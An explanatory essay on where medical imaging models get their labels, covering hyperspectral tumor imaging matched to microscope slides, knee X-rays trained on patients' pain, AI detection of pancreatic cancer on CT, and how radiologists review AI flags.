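The easiest way to label a hyperspectral image is to have a person outline structures on a color rendering. This is reasonable for a liver or a loop of bowel, which people recognize by shape and position, but tumors are harder to identify. In *Hyperspectral Imaging of Head and Neck Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (Halicek, Dormer and colleagues, 2019), a study of 102 patients, pathology assistants selected fresh specimens that were supposed to contain only normal tissue, only tumor, or the edge between them. Examination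 under a microscope confirmed 92% of the normal specimens and 95% of the edges, but only 60% of the tumor specimens, usually because the others also contained some normal tissue. A labeler working from a picture has less information than these assistants, who had the tissue in front of them.

Most studies of tumor detection therefore take their labels from the microscope:

1. A hyperspectral camera records the fresh specimen.
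2. Someone marks the measured places with ink, or keeps a photo that shows where they are.
3. Laboratory staff fix the tissue in formalin, embed it in paraffin, cut a slice a few thousandths of a millimeter thick, stain it and scan it.
4. A pathologist outlines the tumor on the scan.
5. Software stretches one image until it fits the other.
6. Each measured place receives the label of the tissue it now lies on.

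The fifth step is difficult because the third step shrinks, stretches and sometimes tears the tissue. In Feenstra, Lambregts and colleagues (2024), *Deformable multi-modal image registration*, the manual method required about 60 pairs of matching points on each of 113 breast slices. A network that aligned the images automatically scored better than the manual method on two measures, but it had been trained to maximize one of them, and the other mainly compares outlines. Neither measure gives the distance in millimeters between a point inside the tissue and its assigned label.

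Feenstra, van der Stel and colleagues (2024), in *Point Projection Mapping System*, replaced ink with projected spots of light, which landed within about 0.15 or 0.59 millimeters of the intended place, depending on the device. This error doesn't include what happens to the tissue afterwards. Their labels give the percentage of each tissue type, which suits a measurement that covers several types.

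### Accuracy at the tumor's edge

Halicek and colleagues estimate the total error in the boundary's position. Tissue deformation and slices cut at a slightly different level shift the boundary by about 1 millimeter. Depth adds another 1 to 2 millimeters, because light penetrates the tissue and the tumor's edge may slant below the surface. Their edge specimens typically measured 10 by 7 millimeters. If the boundary crosses the middle of the long side, 40% of the surface lies within 2 millimeters of it.

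They therefore scored their models several times, each time leaving out more of the tissue near the boundary. For the most common type of tumor, models trained on a patient's own tumor and normal specimens were 85% accurate when tissue within 1 millimeter of the boundary was left out, 88% at 2 millimeters and 90% at 3. Wrong labels near the edge would produce this pattern, but so would tissue that is already changing near a tumor. The scores at wider distances also come from fewer specimens, because some were too small to include. The higher numbers are also less relevant to surgery, where the tissue close to the edge matters most.

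The same study tested models on patients absent from the training data. Models given full spectra distinguished cancer from normal tissue near the edge significantly better than models given color images. The additional bands therefore contain useful evidence that a person labeling from the color rendering would not have had.

A correct diagnosis can be assigned to the wrong pixel. In *Tissue Classification of Breast Cancer by Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023), Jong, Post and colleagues marked breast specimens with ink spots of about 5 by 5 millimeters, or 100 pixels. The tissue on the microscope slide is a vertical slice through such a spot, only 4 thousandths of a millimeter thick, and nobody knows exactly where in the spot it came from. In an earlier study, the group had given the slide's label to the center pixel.

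Their new method uses the linear mixing model to estimate how much tumor each pixel contains. If the slide shows cancer, the pixel with the highest tumor share gets the label "tumor". If not, the pixel with the lowest tumor share gets the label "healthy". They trained a classifier on 302 places and tested it on 70 places from other patients.

| Spectrum that received the slide's label in training | Tumor places found | Healthy places correctly passed |
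|---|---|---|
| Center pixel | 76% | 85% |
| Average of all 100 pixels | 88% | 85% |
| Pixel chosen by the mixing model | 94% | 85% |

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the test used all 100 pixels under each spot rather than a chosen one. But the test data contained only 17 tumor places. The percentages correspond to 13, 15 and 16 of them, so the improvement is plausible but rests on three cases.

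The method searches for pixels that resemble reference spectra, each taken from a single place, so it may put a tumor's label on the wrong pixel if the tumor has an unusual spectrum. The model also assumes that light from different tissues mixes only in the camera. But scattering inside the tissue can spread a signal over 2 millimeters, or four pixels, so many pixels near an edge are mixed even when the alignment is perfect.

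People labeling a color picture may misidentify the tissue, though they put each label exactly where they intend. Microscope slides usually give the right diagnosis but leave its position uncertain. Using more specimens helps average out position errors if their direction varies between specimens. It doesn't average out shrinkage, which always shifts positions in the same direction. *Personalized digital pipeline for basal cell carcinoma delineation using hyperspectral imaging* explains that no uniform correction works because the amount of shrinkage varies with the tissue and the patient's age.

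Slides also cover much less than color pictures. Jong and colleagues could mark at most three places on each side of a specimen, and they had to exclude 11 of 200 patients because they could not find the ink on the slides. A color picture lets one person label every pixel, which is useful for organs, but the extra labels help little at the edge of a tumor if the person can't see where the edge is.

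### Pretraining without labels

Developers now try to reduce the need for labels by pretraining. In a common version, they hide parts of unlabeled images and train a model to fill them in, so that it learns which spectra and shapes tend to occur together. *SpecAware* (2025) did this with about 400,000 hyperspectral images. *HyperVision* (2026) combined 14,959 ground-based images from 26 datasets with incompatible labels. It replaced those labels with automatically generated ones and learned from an existing vision model, so errors from either source could carry over.

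The overview *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) reports that pretrained models fine-tuned on only a few labels can match models trained on much larger labeled datasets. It also warns that models may behave unpredictably in new scenes. According to *HyperSAM* (2026), most pretrained models still need fine-tuning or an extra output layer for each new scene or task. HyperSAM is meant to work from a user's prompts without tuning, but checking its answers still requires a reference.

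Pretraining therefore reduces the number of training labels needed, but it does not replace the reference standard. A pretrained model may well separate the bare strip from the soybeans, since their spectra differ, but fine-tuning on the field map would still teach it to give both the same label.

Small scenes also limit which models can be tested. Faghih and colleagues had to exclude HyperSIGMA, a large pretrained model, from their comparison because it needs patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and their separated training areas on Salinas had no room for patches larger than 25 by 25.

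*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Multispectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) adapted pretrained satellite models to Indian Pines using 695 labeled pixels, at most 50 per class. A new project could check that many places on the ground. But the test used another 9,671 labels from the same map, and nobody can check those on the ground now because the crops of June 1992 are gone and only the notes and photos remain.

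## Knee X-rays graded by radiologists and by patients' pain

Patients can say how much their knees hurt, so developers who train a network on knee X-rays can label each image with either a radiologist's grade of the damage or the patient's own report of pain. The labels for the Indiana fields can't be checked at the source in this way, because nobody can return to the fields as they were in 1992.

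### The standard grade

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage that cushions a joint. Radiologists usually rate knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis* describes as follows.

| Grade | What the X-ray shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | No narrowing of the gap between the bones and no other changes |
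| 1 | Doubtful narrowing, possible bony lipping at the edges |
| 2 | Definite bony spurs, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some hardening of the bone, possible deformity |
| 4 | Large spurs, marked narrowing, severe hardening, definite deformity |

The scale goes back to a 1957 study of rheumatism among coal miners in northwest England. In that study, different readers' grades for the knee had a correlation of 0.83, according to *Omega-3 Supplementation and Its Effects on Osteoarthritis*. Later studies found anything from poor to substantial agreement. *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that several US insurers require grade 3 or 4 before they approve a knee replacement.

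Radiologists' grades predict pain poorly. Some people with badly worn knees feel little pain, and others with a grade of 0 are in severe pain. In the United States, Black patients also report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Researchers had usually attributed this difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation, which would call for psychological or social support rather than surgery. That reasoning holds only if the grade captures every cause of pain inside the knee.

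### A network trained on pain

In 2021, a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson tested this assumption by training a network to predict pain from knee X-rays, as The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* describes. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The team used 36,369 observations, each covering one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. Patients had rated their pain during activities such as fully straightening the knee, and their ratings gave a score from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than the other patients.

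The network received only the X-ray. Its main task was to predict the pain score, but the team also had it predict the grade and 18 other readings by radiologists, to steer it toward medically meaningful features. Training minimized

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σ (C − Ĉ)²,

where Y is the reported pain, each C is one of the radiologists' readings, Ŷ and Ĉ are the network's predictions, and λ sets how much the readings count. The team trained on 2,877 patients and set the other 1,295 aside until it had fixed the whole procedure. These are the results for the patients it had set aside:

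| | Radiologist's grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in pain explained (R²) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Racial gap that remains, out of 10.6 points | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Share of the racial gap accounted for | 9% | 43% |
| Share of the gap by income accounted for | 16% | 32% |
| Share of the gap by education accounted for | 8% | 30% |

"Accounted for" has a narrow statistical meaning here. The team fitted the equation

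pain = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + c × severity.

1. Without the severity term, b is −10.6, the plain difference between the group averages.
2. With the grade as the measure of severity, b shrinks to −9.7. Black patients score 9.7 points lower than other patients with the same grade.
3. With the network's score instead, b shrinks to −6.1.
4. The share accounted for is the reduction divided by the original gap, so for the network it is 4.5/10.6, or 43% before rounding.

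The reduction of 4.5 points equals c times the difference between the two groups' average scores. A measure therefore accounts for much of the gap only if its average differs between the groups and it is also correlated with pain among patients of the same group. The calculation does not show what causes the pain.

### Race, weight and recording site

The network's finer scale does not fully account for its advantage over the radiologists' five-step grade. When the team divided the network's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the radiologists' groups, the scores still explained 15% of the variance in pain. These coarser scores matched the radiologists' grades for only 49% of knees, so the network was ranking patients differently.

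A more serious possibility is that the network uses a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to measure. Networks can infer race from X-rays, and Black patients in this study reported more pain. A network could therefore predict more pain for X-rays that appear to come from Black patients, whatever the state of the joint.

The team found that the score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education. A one-point difference in predicted pain corresponded to a 0.94-point difference in reported pain before this adjustment and a 0.83-point difference after it. The score also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did, both among Black patients and among the others. These checks rule out a score that reflects only race, but not one that mixes race with the condition of the joint. Suppose a network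 judges joints well but also takes 2 points off for every Black patient. It would pass both checks because it still ranks patients correctly within each group, but the racial gap in pain that it accounts for would grow by almost 2 points.

Retraining the network without any Black patients gives better evidence. Its score then reduced the racial gap in pain 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients. The retrained network can't have learned to associate Black patients' knees with more pain, so it is hard to attribute the roughly one fifth of the gap that its score accounts for to recognition of race. The score could still reflect something linked to pain and more common among Black patients, such as a low income.

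The team concludes that the network needs examples from Black patients to learn what hurts in their knees. This is plausible, but removing those patients from the training data would also remove any shortcut based on race, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 4.9 to 2.3 comes from losing the examples and how much from losing such a shortcut.

Body weight is another possible explanation, since it affects pain and probably shows in an X-ray. Within each of four weight categories, the score explained more of the variance in pain than the grade did. The team also controlled for recording site, visit, age, sex, past injuries and several other factors together, which lowered the 0.94 to 0.77. To check for image artifacts, the team covered one part of an X-ray at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In the published example, it changed most when the joint and its surroundings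 were covered.

In the last check, the model was trained on four of the five recruitment sites and tested on the fifth, with each site held out in turn. If the model had relied on quirks of one clinic's equipment, they would have been of little use at another. The model's score explained 13% of the variance on average, compared with 10% for the grade, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade.

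### Whether the pain is in the knee

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, argues in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that the result shows the pain is in the knee, because otherwise even AI could not find it in an X-ray. Later work on the same collection of X-rays undermines that inference. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* reports that networks predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks relied on clues such as differences in equipment and markers of the clinical site, and when one clue was removed, they learned another.

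So a successful prediction from a knee X-ray doesn't show that the cause is in the knee. The 2021 result depends on its checks, especially the tests at unfamiliar sites and the retraining without Black patients. Both reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

Two of the beer study's researchers had already predicted pain from these X-rays. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) reported an R² of 0.140 with smaller images. Its model flagged more than half of the 710 painful knees in the test data that radiologists had graded 0. But a similar model, with a slightly different cutoff for pain, flagged 39% of the knees below its cutoff, so these detections came with many false alarms. Another version found only 4 of the 472 knees with severe pain, yet its accuracy was 96% because severe pain was rare. The study confirms that the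 X-rays contain some information about pain beyond the grade, but it uses the same patients, so it doesn't show that the result holds for others.

Pain is also a subjective label. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the 2021 study assumes causes inside the knee without giving a causal explanation, and treats the pain score as ground truth. People fill in questionnaires differently, and stress may make the same damage hurt more. But unless stress shows in the X-ray, at least indirectly, its effect is part of the 57% of the gap that the X-ray-based score doesn't explain.

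The score also leaves 84% of the variance in pain unexplained. The 2021 team replies that it set out to explain a difference between groups, and that such studies often explain little of the variation between individuals. This fairly defends the finding about the gap, but it doesn't make the score useful for one patient. Hill and colleagues' model was typically off by 15.7 points, compared with about 17 if every knee had been given the average score.

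The grade and the 18 other readings together explained 73% of the variation in the network's score, but the score predicted pain just as strongly after the team controlled for them. The score therefore contained information about pain that the radiologists' readings lacked. Nobody knows which features the network uses, but signs of soft-tissue damage may be among them. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network can infer such damage from ordinary X-rays.

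For the 22% of observations that came with an MRI scan, radiologists' readings of the scan explained 14% of the variance in pain, while the network's score from the X-ray explained 20%. An MRI scan shows much more of the joint than an X-ray does, so a better sensor probably did not make up for the limits of the radiologists' readings. However, the team had reduced the MRI readings to ten yes-or-no variables, which may have discarded useful detail.

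### Who would qualify for surgery

The team simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for replacement if the patient reports severe pain and the damage is at least grade 3. It then replaced the grade with the network's score, with a cutoff set so that the same number of knees counted as badly damaged. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The share with severe pain that did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

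No patient's treatment changed, and the team calls this part of its analysis speculative. Replacing a joint helps only if the joint causes the pain, and the operations never took place, so their outcomes are unknown. The team suggests showing doctors the score as an aid and says the result needs testing in other populations.

Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, found the same pattern in a different population. They used software to sort 20,030 patients of a large US health system into three groups, one of which had pain out of proportion to its X-ray grades. Black patients made up 54% of this group and about 30% of each of the other two. Patients in this group were less likely to get a knee replacement over time than those in the group with the most joint damage, even after adjustment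 for grade, pain, age, sex and race. The study did not test whether the X-rays contained signs of the extra pain, so the central claim of the 2021 study still lacks an independent check.

### What a label measures

To test its software, the 2021 team also trained the same kind of network to predict the grade, and it reached an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.16 for pain. The grade is easy to predict from an X-ray because radiologists derive it from the same X-ray. The higher R² does not make the grade the better label. Even a perfect copy of the grade would account for only 9% of the racial gap.

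The National Academies published slides on the knee study that describe training on the grade as automation and training on pain as discovery. The slides conclude, "Choice of label dictates outcome." The choice of label also limits tools that help radiologists agree on a grade. These tools can reduce random error, but the grade still omits anything its 1957 definition didn't include.

Replacing an expert's judgment with a recorded number isn't always an improvement. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who both worked on the knee study, warn in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that algorithms trained on a badly measured substitute can reproduce racial bias and spread it. Grote and Keeling cite an algorithm for allocating health resources that could put Black patients at a disadvantage by using costs as the measure. A patient who receives too little care also costs little,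 so a network trained on costs can rate a neglected patient as healthy. Reported pain is closer to what a knee patient wants treated, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate would need a third label that records how much pain the operation would relieve.

### Managers who asked where the labels came from

Hospitals that buy AI tools inherit the developers' choice of label. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 following 23 managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital, most of them practicing radiologists. The managers were considering five tools and began with each one's published accuracy, usually the AUC, the probability that a tool ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A bone-age tool, for example, had a reported AUC of 0.989. The managers then tested the tools on the hospital's own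 images.

| Tool | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels in its test | Managers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumors | Experts' outlines | One senior radiologist | Continue |
| Estimating a child's bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Continue |
| Moving urgent chest X-rays up the queue | Four radiologists | Agreement of two radiologists | Continue |
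| Finding cancer in mammograms | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Classifying lumps in breast ultrasound | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist, some biopsies and follow-up | Unclear |

All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. Some errors were obvious, such as tumor outlines that included part of the scalp. In other cases, the managers began to doubt the labels. When they projected a tumor outline by their own expert on a screen, they found it patchy and could not agree on how to draw a better one, because their field has several standards. A manager testing the bone-age tool admitted, "I have no idea how good we are."

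They also found that labelers had worked with less information than radiologists normally use. The people reading images for the mammogram tool had not looked at the patients' earlier mammograms, so that the comparison with the software would be fair. Radiologists regard skipping that step in ordinary practice as malpractice. The ultrasound tool received two cropped images and none of the patient's history. In these cases, a practicing radiologist knew things that were not in the sensor record, so even a perfect reading of the image could fall short of good care.

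Lebovitz and colleagues studied one hospital and an early generation of tools, and they don't separate the effect of poor labels from the ordinary difficulty of moving software to a new hospital. They do report how the managers made decisions without a reliable measure of accuracy. The managers continued with the brain and bone-age tools because the existing methods were also poor, and with the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays.

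Only the developers of the two breast tools had used biopsies or later follow-up as labels. The hospital tested these tools mostly against a single radiologist's opinion, because better evidence was expensive and a missed cancer might take a year or more to show. When a tool and the radiologist disagreed, the managers often could not tell which was right.

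## Pancreatic cancer on CT scans that look normal

Radiologists often can't see early pancreatic cancer on a routine CT scan, so they can't mark it for a model to learn from. A team at Alibaba instead took labels from surgery results and a clearer scan of the same patient. A team at the Mayo Clinic collected old scans that doctors had read as normal and labeled each by whether the patient later developed cancer.

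Both teams focused on ductal adenocarcinoma, the common form that people usually mean by pancreatic cancer. It kills about 466,000 people a year, and doctors typically find it too late to operate. To look for it, they inject a dye that makes tumors stand out on the scan. Hospitals also take huge numbers of plain scans, without dye, for other reasons, and even a chest scan often includes part of the pancreas.

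### Outlines copied from a clearer scan

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, trained the Alibaba system, called PANDA, on plain scans of 3,208 patients at a Shanghai hospital. Of these, 1,431 had pancreatic cancer, 839 had other lesions such as cysts or chronic inflammation, and 938 had a healthy pancreas. The labels for a patient with a lesion came from several steps:

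1. The hospital took a plain scan and contrast scans of the patient.
2. Surgeons removed the lesion, and a pathologist identified it.
3. An experienced radiologist outlined the lesion on a contrast scan.
4. Software worked out how to shift and stretch one scan so that the organs lined up with those in the other. This is called image registration.
5. The software moved the outline in the same way, which placed it on the plain scan.
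6. The network received only the plain scan and learned to reproduce the outline and the diagnosis.

For the healthy patients, the researchers confirmed that no pancreatic disease had appeared two years later.

Suppose m(y) is 1 at points inside the radiologist's outline and 0 everywhere else. If T(x) is the point on the contrast scan that matches point *x* on the plain scan, the copied outline is m(T(x)). An error in T puts the outline in the wrong place but leaves the diagnosis correct. The part of PANDA that detects lesions learns from both labels by minimizing

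L = L_outline + 0.3 × L_patient,

where L_outline measures how badly the predicted outline fits the copied one, and L_patient measures the error in deciding whether the patient has any lesion at all.

This is cross-modal supervision, as with the camera that labeled radio echoes. The pancreas suits this method because it is solid and stays roughly in place between scans, whereas the tissue on a microscope slide has shrunk and torn. Alibaba's team later used the same method for the esophagus, which moves with every swallow. According to 申's Chinese news article *不插管的食管癌筛查，达摩院从一张肺部CT开始*, the team first used endoscopy and pathology reports to locate each tumor to within centimeters. Two doctors then independently outlined it on a contrast scan.

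Neither of PANDA's labels depended on what anyone had seen on a plain scan, so training on them did not teach the network to miss what people miss on those scans. Its examples were still limited to lesions that doctors had found by other means and surgeons had removed.

### How PANDA compared with radiologists

Cao and colleagues tested PANDA on 291 new patients, 108 of them with pancreatic cancer. They also asked 33 radiologists from 12 institutions to classify each plain scan as cancer, another lesion or normal. At least a month later, the same radiologists classified the scans again with PANDA's outlines and probabilities on the screen. Another 15 specialists read the contrast scans. Converted from percentages into patients, the results are roughly these:

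| | Cancers identified, out of 108 | Other patients wrongly classified as having cancer, out of 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader, plain scan | 63 | 17 |
| Average reader, plain scan and PANDA's output | 85 | 11 |
| PANDA alone, plain scan | 100 | 5 |
| Average specialist, contrast scans | 86 | 6 |

PANDA's sensitivity for cancer was 92.6%, 34.1 percentage points above the average unaided reader's. Part of that lead comes from telling cancer apart from other lesions. In detecting lesions of any kind, the lead was 14.7 points.

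The unaided readers found more than half of the cancers, so many of these tumors were visible on plain scans. In Wang's New York Times article, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, the pancreatic surgeon Diane Simeone said some of the study's tumors should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. But other evidence shows PANDA can use signs that readers easily overlook. In a test on chest scans, it flagged 75% of the patients whose cancer lay entirely outside the image, because a tumor can widen a part of the pancreatic duct that is still in view.

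The researchers then ran PANDA on the scans of 20,530 consecutive patients and reported a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for lesions of any kind. These figures overstate the accuracy of the original system, which had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 99.0% on the first 16,420 patients. After the researchers retrained it on its mistakes, the new version reached a specificity of 99.9% on the other 4,110 patients. That figure excludes false alarms caused by other disease in or near the pancreas.

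The follow-up was also short, as the scans dated from December 2021 and February 2022 and the evaluation took place between July and October 2022. If both the doctors and PANDA missed a cancer and it was still undiagnosed by then, the patient counted as healthy, so the true sensitivity may be lower than reported. Across the two groups, PANDA detected five cancers and 26 other lesions that doctors had missed at the first visit.

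### Scans from before the diagnosis

The Mayo Clinic system, REDMOD, published in the journal *Gut* in April 2026, was trained on scans of cancers that nobody had found at the time. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, the study included 219 patients who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer after radiologists had seen no sign of disease on their abdominal scans. The scan came 3 to 12 months before the diagnosis in 87 cases, 12 to 24 months before in 76, and more than 24 months before in 56. The comparison group was 1,243 patients who had not developed the disease up to three years later.

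Labelers had no visible tumor to outline, so each scan's only label was whether the patient later got pancreatic cancer. Software found the borders of the pancreas and measured the texture of the tissue inside. The model learned which textures were more common in people who later got cancer.

GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before* reports that, on a separate set of test scans, REDMOD identified 73.0% of the future cancer patients and correctly classified 81.1% of the others as negative. Two abdominal radiologists, three years past their residency according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), identified 38.9% of the future patients. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD identified 68% of them and the radiologists identified 23%. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* reports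 that REDMOD's sensitivity was only slightly higher closer to diagnosis, at 75% for each of the two shorter intervals.

Comparing sensitivity alone overstates REDMOD's advantage over the radiologists, because anyone can find more cancers by flagging more people. REDMOD flagged about 19% of the people who stayed free of cancer, and the radiologists had higher specificity in some comparisons.

The reported median lead time of 475 days is the gap between the scan and the diagnosis, so it depends on when patients happened to have a scan. The meta-analysis *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* lists a 2023 US study of a different model that used 233 pre-diagnosis scans with the same median gap.

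A later diagnosis is better evidence than a radiologist's reading of a scan with nothing visible on it, but it does not show that the patient already had a tumor when the scan was taken. Some patients may have had no tumor two years before diagnosis, in which case REDMOD could have learned signs of a condition that raises the risk of cancer. It could also have learned signs of age, since the people later diagnosed were 69 on average and the comparison group 64, although the researchers had matched the groups by age. A risk score may still be useful, but a surgeon could not conclude from it that there is a tumor to remove.

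One way to separate the explanations is to check whether the suspicious texture lies where the tumor later appears. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment*, researchers are still studying this. Results from one collection of scans may also not hold for another. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* describes a 2022 model that correctly classified 95% of pre-diagnosis scans and 90% of controls, well above REDMOD's figures.

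### PANDA in hospitals

PANDA is already in use in China. By 2025, pilot studies had screened more than 100,000 people and found 16 pancreatic cancers that ordinary care had missed, four of them at an early stage, according to ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*. The US Food and Drug Administration has given PANDA "breakthrough device" status, which speeds up its review but is not an approval.

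The most detailed account comes from a hospital in Ningbo, where PANDA has checked scans ordered for other reasons since November 2024. Wang reported in January 2026 that it had analyzed more than 180,000 scans and issued about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided that about 300 of those needed follow-up, and the system had helped them find about two dozen cancers, 14 of them early. Roughly one alert in 60 led to a cancer diagnosis. Cao and colleagues had forecast about one in ten for screening, but they counted only flags for ductal cancer, while some of the hospital's alerts were for inflammation.

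According to the Chinese newspaper article *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026), the hospital had analyzed more than 240,000 scans by August 2026 and found 84 cancers, 43 of them early. The first 180,000 scans had produced two dozen cancers, and the next 60,000 are unlikely to have produced 60 more, so the two reports probably count different things.

*阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* (陈, 2026), a Chinese history of the project, describes a 75-year-old woman in Shanghai who had a scan to check her lungs. The tumor was outside the scanned area, but PANDA flagged a widened duct. A contrast scan then showed a 1.8-centimeter mass, and the pathologist found that only 1 millimeter of it was invasive cancer.

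The doctors in Ningbo set aside about 1,100 alerts. The hospital's follow-up results are selective labels, because if one of those patients had a cancer that no specialist could see on the scan, the hospital would learn of it only when the patient came back ill.

### When a reviewer cannot confirm a flag

Hospitals generally want a doctor to approve what an AI system finds. In the reader study, PANDA's output raised radiologists' average sensitivity by 20.5 points, to about 79%. That was still about 14 points below PANDA alone, and the assisted radiologists also raised more false alarms than PANDA did. On average, they would have done better on both measures if they had passed on PANDA's answers unchanged.

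Cao and colleagues suggest that readers might have rejected correct flags because general radiologists still doubt the AI's results. Such doubt is reasonable when the software outlines tissue that looks normal, because the reader cannot check it. Readers in the study also had to settle on an answer, whereas a doctor with a patient could order another scan.

Trusting the system more would not solve the problem, because readers would then accept more of its mistakes. Following a computer's suggestion without enough checking is called *automation bias*, and GI & Hepatology News lists it among the risks of using REDMOD. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope, five radiologists looked at CT scans of the colon and decided which polyps a doctor should remove. With the help of a model that was 83% accurate on its own, they changed 66 decisions, their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.69 to 0.92, and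 their accuracy improved. But the model was wrong about 17% of the polyps, and readers who all follow the same output will make the same mistakes.

Reviewers who can't see the evidence on a scan both reject correct flags and accept wrong ones because they can't tell the two apart. A useful reviewer accepts a much larger share of the correct flags than of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees nothing on the scan accepts the same share of each, which might be 30% for someone skeptical and 90% for someone trusting. In both cases, an accepted flag is no more likely to be correct than it was before the review, and the reviewer dismisses some of the cancers that the system found.

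### The Swedish mammography trial

Review can work well when radiologists can see much of what the software marks. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious places on the images. One radiologist read the mammograms rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

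| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screen. They are the main evidence of what a screening program missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which it describes as 12% fewer. The trial doesn't establish a drop, because the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which includes 1. It does show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. Sensitivity was higher with AI support, a statistically significant difference, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

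The unchanged specificity suggests that radiologists were not accepting false marks in large numbers. This is good evidence for the procedure as a whole, but the trial compared it with two human readers, not with the software alone, so unlike the PANDA study, it can't show how many correct marks the radiologists dismissed. The English screening data showed that two people reading the same mammogram tend to miss the same cancers, so replacing one of them with software may help partly because the software makes different mistakes.

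### Ninety true flags among a thousand false ones

Pancreatic cancer is so rare that most of the people flagged by even an accurate system don't have it. Suppose 100 people in a group of 100,000 have the disease. A system with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 90 of them, along with 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. About one in twelve of its flags (90 of 1,089) would be correct.

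The next table repeats the calculation with other figures. The third row uses Cao and colleagues' estimate of 13 cases per 100,000 adults. The last two rows apply REDMOD's test results to the same group of 100,000, first with 100 cancers and then with 1,000, a number that might occur in a high-risk group.

| Cancers per 100,000 people | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
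|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 13 | 90% | 99.9% | 12 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 73% | 81.1% | 73 | 18,881 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 81.1% | 730 | 18,711 | 4% |

*Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force advises against screening adults without known high-risk features, because the disease is rare and false alarms can do harm. REDMOD's developers have high-risk patients in mind, such as people with recent-onset diabetes and other warning signs.

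Suppose a doctor now reviews the 1,089 flags. The ratio of true to false flags changes from 90 : 999 to

(90 × a) : (999 × b).

If the doctor looks at the same scan and can't see the cancers, *a* equals *b* and the ratio stays the same. Accepting half the flags leaves 45 true and about 500 false ones, and another 45 patients go home with an undetected cancer. A reviewer can still remove false flags that have a visible explanation. In PANDA's first real-world test, radiologists could easily rule out 70 of 76 false alarms. Removing such flags lowers *b*, but it doesn't help when the flagged scan looks normal.

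A second test can separate the remaining cases because it records something the first scan did not. Suppose it detects 90% of the cancers and gives a false alarm in 5% of the healthy people, independently of the first result. Then 81 true flags and 50 false ones remain, so about 62% of them are correct.

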